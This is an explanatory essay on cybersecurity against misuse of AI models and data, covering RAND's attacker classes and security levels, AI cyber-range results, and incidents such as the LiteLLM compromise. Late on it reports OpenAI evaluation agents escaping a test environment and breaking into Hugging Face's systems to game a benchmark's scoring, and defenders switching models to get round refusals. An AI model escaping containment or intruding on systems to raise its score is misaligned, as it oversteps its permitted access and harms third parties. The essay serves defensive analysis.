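# Cybersecurity as a safeguard against the malicious reuse of data and AI systems

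## What does it mean to repurpose data or an AI system, and what can cybersecurity do about it?

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the information on them from people who have no permission to use or change them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about guarding stored information against "unauthorized use or modification" in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this protection more important, because a trained AI model is stored as a file that anyone with a copy and the right hardware can use.

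Repurposing means using data or an AI system for a harmful purpose that its holder did not intend. Health and ancestry records that customers handed over out of curiosity can help someone blackmail or discriminate against them. Software that warns chemists away from poisonous compounds can also help someone find them. Biologists call this problem dual use, and *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) applies their experience with it to AI.

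### Data, weights and access

*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and maintenance. Training data, the examples from which a model learns, enter early and can include text, images, genomes and laboratory measurements. During training, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples well. Later, during inference, the finished model runs on new input.

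Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and get back outputs without giving the customer the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Data are worth protecting even when good models are freely available. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* that a shortage of well-curated data relevant to pathogen design may currently limit how much AI tools can help an attacker. Larger and better datasets would ease that shortage for everyone, including people who want to fine-tune an open-weight model (train it further) to cause harm.

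### Three routes

An outsider can copy data or model weights out of a protected system without permission, which is usually called exfiltration. The thief can then run the model on other hardware, without the filters, account bans and activity logs that the developer built around the service. The copy keeps any training to refuse harmful requests, but someone who controls the weights can undo that training, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

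Another route is to use the service without permission. An intruder may sign in with a stolen password or API key, or a paying customer may bypass the limits on what the model will do. Because the weights stay on the server, the operator can watch the requests and close the account. This route can still lead to copying, because someone who sends enough queries may extract information about the model or train an imitation on its outputs.

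The remaining route is to hijack a system that is already running. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web or running code. A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses to that design. An attacker who can plant text in a web page or document that the agent will read may be able to redirect it. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the system or an account on it, and gains whatever access the owner has given the agent.

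In the second and third cases, the owner can still shut the system off. That is no longer possible once the weights have been stolen, which is why so much of the security work on AI models concentrates on preventing their theft.

### What a security breach violates

Security specialists traditionally sort breaches by which of three properties the attacker violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information, and exfiltration breaks it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the information or the system's behaviour. Hijacking an agent breaks integrity, and often confidentiality too, when the agent then hands over private files. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and an attacker can break it by flooding a service with requests until it stops responding.

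Unauthorised use fits this scheme badly. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into helping with a crime may learn none of the developer's secrets, alter nothing and leave the service running for everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues keep the traditional three categories (with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, to cover leaks of training data as well as of weights) and add a fourth for generative AI, misuse enablement, which covers deliberate attempts to get around the technical restrictions that an owner has put on a system's use. An integrity violation, in their terms, forces a system to fail at its intended objectives and to produce what the attacker wants. Both categories describe a change of use, but an integrity violation overrides the user's purposes, while misuse enablement overrides the owner's.

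The EU AI Act's *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes cybersecurity's role as making AI systems resilient against malicious third parties who try to alter the systems' "use, behaviour, performance" or compromise their security properties. Its examples include poisoned training data, inputs crafted to mislead a model, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training set), and weaknesses in the underlying computing infrastructure. Theft of model weights is not among the examples, although the reference to security properties is broad enough to cover it. The recital calls for suitable measures from providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that excludes many AI systems.

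The NIST taxonomy is narrower, covering attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaving attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity. It therefore includes extracting a model's weights through queries but not stealing them by breaking into a server, though the developer loses the same thing either way. To tell the two kinds of weakness apart, DSIT calls a weakness an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of AI, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page, and a software vulnerability if it would exist without AI, such as an unpatched server.

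The distinction affects how much we should trust a defence. Patching is a well-established practice, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning methods lack the security proofs that some cryptography has. They also note that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work in practice, but a new attack can defeat them.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

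Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. How much it protects depends on where the information is.

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk or in a backup, so a thief who takes the disk without the key can't read them. Encryption in transit protects information moving between machines, so an eavesdropper on the network learns little. Both are standard practice in computing, but neither protects data while it is being processed. To run a model, an ordinary processor needs the weights and the user's request in readable form, so the machine decrypts them into its memory. An intruder who controls the machine while the model is running, or a dishonest administrator, may be able to read them there.

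Encryption in use is meant to close the gap. The main approach is confidential computing, which runs the computation inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's own operator cannot read. The hardware produces a signed report of which software is running there, a step known as attestation, and the area receives a key only if the report shows the right software. Aveggio and colleagues suggest exploring confidential computing as a way to protect detailed test results on biological AI tools. These results help developers improve the tools, but could also show an attacker which tool is best for causing harm. A protected area might let developers get the feedback without exposing the results.

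None of this helps when the system works as designed but the wrong person is using it. A server decrypts records for anyone who signs in successfully, including a thief with a customer's password. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model's answers can also reveal something about its training data, even if cryptographic methods protected the data and parameters throughout training.

### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

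All of these measures control who can reach a model or a dataset, but not what people with legitimate access do with it, as a well-known drug discovery experiment showed.

The organisers of a biennial arms-control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, to talk about how someone might misuse AI in its field. The researchers had never considered this before, according to *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an account published by King's College London, one co-author's university. To prepare, Urbina and colleagues took software the company used to search for medicines, which normally penalised molecules for predicted toxicity, and changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules.

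King's College London describes the candidate molecules as highly toxic, but their toxicity was only predicted, and nobody made or tested any of them as part of the exercise. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* more carefully concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a system and how much it then produces, but not how toxic the particular structures would be. An attacker would still have to make a substance, which is a real obstacle, although the researchers warned that checks on companies offering chemical synthesis were weak.

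Urbina and colleagues already held the model and the data and had every right to use them, so better passwords or encryption would not have prevented the reuse. An organisation can guard against a lone insider, for instance by logging changes to important software or requiring a second person to approve them, but its access controls cannot stop the organisation itself from repurposing its own data and models.

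Security would be a considerable obstacle to an outsider who wanted to repeat the run with the company's software. The researchers recommended offering models through a public API and releasing code and data only on request. API users who can submit requests but cannot edit the software cannot reverse the scoring unless the operator provides a way to do so. The researchers also proposed ethical training for scientists and a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for non-therapeutic ends. These measures are aimed at authorised users, whom an API operator may never have reason to suspect.

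### One safeguard among several

Concern over that experiment contributed to a broader framework for biomedical AI, which Trotsyuk, Magnus and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2024. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the project, traces the framework in *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) to an ethics review process in which researchers asked for help with possible misuse of their work and "had no idea of what to do".

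The framework starts from three areas of risk. In drug and chemical discovery, someone may use a therapeutic tool to make toxic agents. Synthetic data, generated to stand in for real patient records, may produce fake or misleading results. Ambient intelligence, the passive monitoring of patients by sensors, may become a means of surveillance. Trotsyuk and colleagues recommend that researchers build in protections such as restricted access, bias audits of the underlying data, and transparency about how a model works and what went into it. They want the review to continue throughout a project and involve other stakeholders, and they propose protocols for stopping a project, or a particular actor, when the risks outweigh the benefits.

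That list, as Stanford HAI gives it, has no separate entry for cybersecurity. It belongs under restricted access, because a rule about who may use a model does little if an intruder can ignore it. Cybersecurity can do less for the other measures, since auditing for bias takes scientific judgement and the decision to stop a project belongs to the people responsible for it. In patient monitoring, for example, good security can keep outsiders away from the sensor feed, but it won't stop a government with lawful access from using the feed to watch people, because the system treats that government as an authorised user.

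Aveggio and colleagues give cybersecurity a more explicit role in biological research, as part of the infrastructure for tiered access. Low-risk data stay open to all, and legitimate users get controlled access to the more dangerous datasets. Deciding what belongs in the controlled tier requires some knowledge of what a model can do, and Pannu and colleagues propose that developers evaluate biological models before deployment, starting with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. Practice is far behind these proposals. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

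### Why a copy is different from a stolen object

Unlike stealing a painting, copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner can keep using it and may not notice the theft. Recovering the thief's copy does little to solve the problem, because more copies are easy to make and the owner cannot know how many exist.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe took about six months to confirm that customers' data had been stolen. The UK data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives the dates in *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025). In April 2023 an attacker began signing in to customers' accounts with passwords from earlier, unrelated breaches. The company investigated isolated unauthorised activity in July, and in August it dismissed a claim of data theft as a hoax. It began a full investigation only in October, after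 an employee found the stolen data advertised for sale on Reddit.

The attacker used passwords to reach genetic information. The owner of a stolen password can make it worthless by replacing it, but a genome keeps its value to a thief whatever its owner does. One of the people affected told the ICO that such information "cannot be changed or reissued like a password or credit card number". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the regulator found no evidence that the attacker had downloaded raw DNA files, though the attacker had accessed them. But the exposed information included family trees and genetic health predispositions, which also cannot be reissued.

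Model weights are irrevocable in the same sense. After a theft, a developer can change every password and key and train a better model, but the stolen file will still run. If a revocable secret such as a key is stolen, an owner who notices within the hour can cancel it and prevent most of the harm. With weights or genomes, the owner has to detect the theft while the transfer is still under way, because afterward they can at best hinder what people do with the copy. How hard it is to stop the transfer depends on the attacker, who could be anyone from an amateur to an intelligence service of one of the most capable states.

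## Who would steal models or data, and how strong must the defence be?

An organisation needs to decide whom it is defending against before it can choose its defences sensibly. Security specialists record that decision in a threat model, which states what needs protection, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, published a threat model for the weights of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

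RAND sorts operations, rather than people, into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on what an attacker can put into a single attempt. Each class has a matching security level (SL) meant to stop operations of that class.

| Class | Typical actor | Staff | Time | Budget | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
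| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
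| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A criminal gang that spends months attacking one chosen company is running an OC3 operation, but the same gang sending one phishing email to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. RAND estimates that the top states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. The claimed protection is also weaker at the highest security level, since a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" operations at the matching OC level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

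### Thirty-eight ways towards the weights

RAND defines an attack vector as a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. It lists 38 in nine categories, and a real theft would probably combine several. Most have already worked against other kinds of target. The table gives one example from each category, with RAND's feasibility scores for three of the attacker classes, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

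| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the company has not updated | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Finding a flaw in the encryption or login scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding another, less secure copy of the weights | 2 | 3 | 5 |
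| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that causes the server to run code | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communication line | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small rigged device on the premises | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with outside code that the company builds into its own | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 4 | 5 |

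Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. A company can patch every server within an hour and still have its weights stolen by a technician who needs money to pay debts. Some attack techniques are cheaper than many professionals realise. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

### How the experts scored feasibility

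The authors based the scores on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31), including government security personnel, security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, commented on the draft scores, and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks rather than numbers, so the published score is a rough centre of opinion, not a true average. The authors overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

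So the scores are expert estimates, not measured rates. The rates for states would be hard to measure anyway, because many of the national security experts said the public had never learned of the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about. The experts also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where the stakes are highest.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. Success means only that the technique brought the attacker closer to the weights, not that the attacker stole them. The scores apply to a hypothetical average technology company at SL1, not to a well-defended laboratory.

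Each score also covers only one operation. Suppose ten groups independently try an attack that has a 10% chance of working, which would score a 1. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a defence that stops one group may well stop the next. But a company that many groups target can still face a substantial risk of theft even if each attack scores low.

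RAND used the scores to assign each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker class scored above 1 on the vector that the measure counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so protection against it starts at SL3. RAND then adjusted the results with the experts, partly so that no level depends on a single barrier.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and regular updates. SL2 requires good practice everywhere, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and adds outside reviews and rapid incident response. At SL3, the developer must assume that someone hostile already has access, and needs two independent layers of security. At SL4, the developer needs four layers and can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. SL5 requires eight layers, and the weights must stay on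 a completely isolated network except where customers are using the model.

Experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. So many state operations are secret that there is too little public evidence to settle the disagreement.

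### Attackers who start with access

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A disgruntled researcher has no team or million-dollar budget, and perhaps no hacking skills, but may already have access that a gang would spend months trying to get.

Under this grouping, the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can complete the whole SL2 list and still be poorly protected against its own staff.

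Access is often wider than managers think. Experts told RAND about "break glass" accounts, which give some operations or legal staff emergency access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the encryption keys. These accounts bypass the normal defences, and some of the departments that hold them know little about technology.

Suppliers and contractors can have the same kind of head start. An outside auditor may have privileged access to the internal network, and the thieves who robbed the US retailer Target got in through its heating and ventilation contractor. RAND's experts scored attacks through the services and equipment an organisation uses at 4 for OC3 and 5 for both classes of state attacker. At SL3, everyone in the supply chain, including suppliers of air conditioners, needs security that matches the organisation's own.

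For both staff and contractors, SL3 relies on giving fewer people access to the weights, making them work through software that cannot easily copy the file, requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and monitoring what everyone does. Experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

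The scale from OC1 to OC5 does not separate an attacker's resources from their access. A state can bribe an administrator or get its own agent hired, which gives a patient, well-resourced attacker an insider's access. RAND scores this kind of attack at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A good threat model therefore records each attacker's starting access (none, a customer's account, a contractor's login or an administrator's) as well as their class.

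### Weights, datasets and know-how

Weights are attractive to steal because a thief can then run the model without paying to train it. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes).

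Weights are easier to guard than most information. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a defender has a chance to notice or block the transfer if a thief tries to copy one. Most people can also use a model through an interface such as an API, without needing to read the whole file.

Datasets rarely have these advantages. RAND left training data out of its analysis partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it, so they don't have exclusive control of it. Holders of medical or genomic datasets usually do, but many researchers may need access, and each approved user adds an account that someone could steal. Partial theft is also more harmful than it is with model weights, because a tenth of a weights file is of little use to anyone, but patients whose records are in a stolen tenth of an archive lose their privacy completely.

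Know-how is the hardest thing to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Developers keep this knowledge in code, documents, messages and their employees' heads. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, so an employee can reveal them in a careless conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data that might stop a terabyte transfer don't prevent this.

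The new report, also from RAND, lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories. It takes most of them from the earlier list and adds six, including former employees, people who draw information out of experts in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The eavesdropping and surveillance category has grown from three vectors to nine, and human intelligence from five to seven. These counts partly depend on how finely each category was divided.

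Twenty experts contributed, half of them in person at a workshop in May 2025. They rated human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, even OC1. This differs markedly from the 2024 scores, in which bribery was out of reach for OC1 and OC2. The higher rating makes sense for know-how, because an amateur would struggle to recruit someone who can copy the weights but could learn know-how from a former employee who talks too freely, without recruiting anyone.

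Five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) are designed to defend against the same five attacker classes. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share ideas only with the teams that need them. ISL3 sets up formal compartments with access lists, and ISL4 separates them cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on the protected ideas, and staff might have to live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so the strictest levels would slow down research.

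A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen technique, which can then improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think an organisation might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, if it expects thieves are more likely to target the weights.

### When AI does part of the attacker's work

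RAND defined its classes with human attackers in mind. Budget, staff and skill rise together from one class to the next, because a more capable operation needed more and better people. AI could change this by giving one person with little money the skills of a team.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looks for this effect with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a whole attack without human help. The range called The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December.

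| Range | Model | Tested (2026) | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
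| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

No model had finished The Last Ones before April. The networks in the spring tests were small and undefended, and the AI Security Institute gave the models their initial access. The results showed that a model could complete a long attack under these conditions, but revealed little about how it would do against a well-defended company.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) addressed part of that gap. Its Zero Energy range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Specialists reviewed the range's security design, and no route in was planted for the model to find. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research network. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also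 reports that an unrelated fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker in RAND's OC1 class, with $1,000 and several days, could pay for five such runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

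That doesn't mean every amateur can break into a hardened company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work towards, although they still had no login credentials. Nobody was watching the network, so the range lacked the basic incident response that RAND's list calls for even at SL1. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

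The results may understate the danger, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve its performance. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A separate test, which the security firm Irregular carried out with OpenAI, points to the same jump between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

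The pace at which AI cyber capability improves is hard to plan for. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the next models beat even that trend by a wide margin. A company that reviews its threat model once a year could easily spend most of that year defending against the wrong attacker.

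RAND's classes still describe what a defence must withstand, but a small budget is no longer good evidence of a weak attacker. The 2024 scores for digital attacks need revising first. RAND gave finding and using previously unknown software flaws a 1 for OC1 and a 2 for OC2, and both scores now look low for anyone with an unrestricted frontier model. Other scores should remain more accurate, because no model can give criminals legal cover, access to a country's communication lines or an agent on the target's staff. AI therefore probably narrows the gap between amateurs and syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states.

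How strong the defence must be depends largely on who can get an unrestricted model. One way to get one is to steal a frontier model's weights. The stolen model could then help the thief, and anyone the thief shares it with, steal the next one.

### A hospital archive and a frontier developer

RAND's levels indicate what it takes to stop a given attacker, but each organisation decides which attackers it needs to stop. That depends on how much harm a theft would do and who would be willing to attempt it.

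A hospital that stores the genomes of 100,000 patients and lets outside researchers study them is most likely to be attacked by criminals who want a ransom or data to sell, and by people who already have an account. SL2 would stop most opportunistic professionals, but it doesn't cover insiders, and cheap AI help may let a lone professional work like a team. As with 23andMe, patients also couldn't change their genomes after a theft. SL3 is therefore a sensible target for the archive.

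The hospital would appoint few administrators, let researchers analyse the data through a narrow interface without downloading them, monitor that use, and hold its suppliers to the same standard. It can skip the measures that only make sense for an AI model, and it doesn't need to bring every computer on the wards up to SL3 if the archive is on a separate system they cannot reach. SL4 would add specialised hardware on every outside connection and protection against electronic eavesdropping, which most hospitals could hardly justify. The hospital would need more than SL3 if a foreign intelligence service had a strong reason to want the archive, for instance because it covered much of a country's armed forces.

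A developer whose newest model can do what the Astra models did in Zero Energy should expect to be the target of an OC4 operation, because a state could use the stolen weights immediately and the top states can each run more than 100 such operations a year. Those weights need at least SL4. If the model is so valuable that stealing it would rank among a leading state's few highest priorities, they need SL5, which RAND judged in 2024 to be "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

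Some SL5 measures may take years to put in place, so the developer has to start before it has trained the model that needs them. It can spend less effort guarding the weights of older models once an open-weight model can do the same things. ISL3 is a reasonable starting point for protecting its know-how, since that level introduces formal compartments and a programme against insider threats, and any researcher who leaves for a competitor takes some of that knowledge along.

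## What have the breaches so far shown?

The public record contains many thefts of passwords and personal data, but hardly any of AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023, but Meta had already sent them to outside researchers, so the leak did not require a break-in.

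This finding offers only limited reassurance, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and a state that succeeds has good reason to keep the theft secret. A developer that does notice may not want to tell its investors and customers. Laws on personal data often force companies to tell the people affected by a breach, but they may not apply to stolen weights, since a weights file need not contain anyone's personal data.

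The lack of reported thefts is weaker evidence that none has happened if thefts often stay secret. To illustrate, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a thief has already copied a frontier model's weights. If nine in ten such thefts become public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4%, which is (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7). If only one in five becomes public, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. Nobody knows the real disclosure rate, but RAND's interviews with national security experts suggest that it is low for state operations.

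Incidents that became public provide better evidence. They show how people and AI agents got past the defences of companies that build or serve AI models, though none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. According to the prosecutors' case, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The 2025 indictment put the total at more than 1,000 files. Prosecutors also say he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

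A US jury found that a former Google engineer had stolen more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The documents covered Google's custom chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. This know-how could help a competitor build the machines for training a model, but it doesn't include model weights, so it wouldn't let anyone run one of Google's models.

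Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claims that Ding never told Google about his ties to two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office. Any monitoring Google had in place failed to stop the uploads, which lasted almost a year, and Ding still had the files and his job seven months after they ended.

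The SL3 measures against insiders would have helped most. Google could have blocked uploads from work machines to personal accounts, or raised an alarm when one employee sent out hundreds of confidential files. Formal compartments might have reduced the number of files he could open. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a network in a given time, would have done little to stop 2,000 pages from leaving.

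In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

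The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. In September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months. The US State Department then sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. These penalties may deter other employees, but people who have already learned the designs will still know them.

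### From LiteLLM to Claude Mythos Preview

LiteLLM is open-source software that passes a program's requests to language models from many companies, so it tends to run on machines that hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026, according to CircleCI's *Reminder*, someone published two tampered versions on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. One of them included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes malicious code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to the attacker.

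LiteLLM traces the breach to a compromised version of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that the project ran automatically during its build process. Every step of that process shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing new releases were permanently available. The compromised scanner could therefore reach them, although it didn't need them.

Separate environments would have kept the scanner away from the publishing credentials. Credentials that expired within minutes would have been much less useful to a thief. Companies that used LiteLLM could also have protected themselves by installing only versions they had already checked, rather than installing new releases automatically.

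The compromise affected Mercor, a contractor that supplies AI companies with experts to help train their models. Information exposed at Mercor reportedly helped outsiders reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and use it without authorisation. Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated corporate attack. LiteLLM has explained its own part in detail, but the link between Mercor and Mythos rests on press accounts.

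If those accounts are right, the outsiders used the model but did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. Even temporary access matters when a model can carry out a long cyberattack by itself. The defence is to check who sends each request, including those that come through a contractor's systems, so that nobody can use a model just by knowing where it is hosted.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

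Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open-weight models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed an intrusion into part of its production systems to an autonomous AI agent system. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) describes the episode as a security incident during a model evaluation.

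The agents had escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. But METR, an AI evaluation organisation that OpenAI brought in to assess the agents' behaviour, found in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On either account, the agents broke into another company's systems to get a better result.

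The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Tampering would have been much worse, because a malicious change to a popular model could spread to everyone who downloaded it.

The agents that breached Hugging Face also got into code that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the agents had exploited a security gap in the customer's code and that Modal's own systems had no flaw.

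Hugging Face detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with AI tools. The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a model may be unable to distinguish the two. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) for broad access to AI "for every defender, everywhere". His company has an interest in open models, but its experience supports the narrower point that defenders need such access arranged before an attack begins.

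OpenAI could have prevented the breaches most directly by using a test environment with no working route to the internet, which would have kept the agents from reaching either company. Hugging Face could have limited the damage by giving each service credentials that gave access only to what that service needed.

The incident also complicates the threat models in RAND's framework, because they start from a person or organisation that wants something from the target, and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. A company may now have to defend itself against AI systems whose owners do not intend to attack it.

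### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

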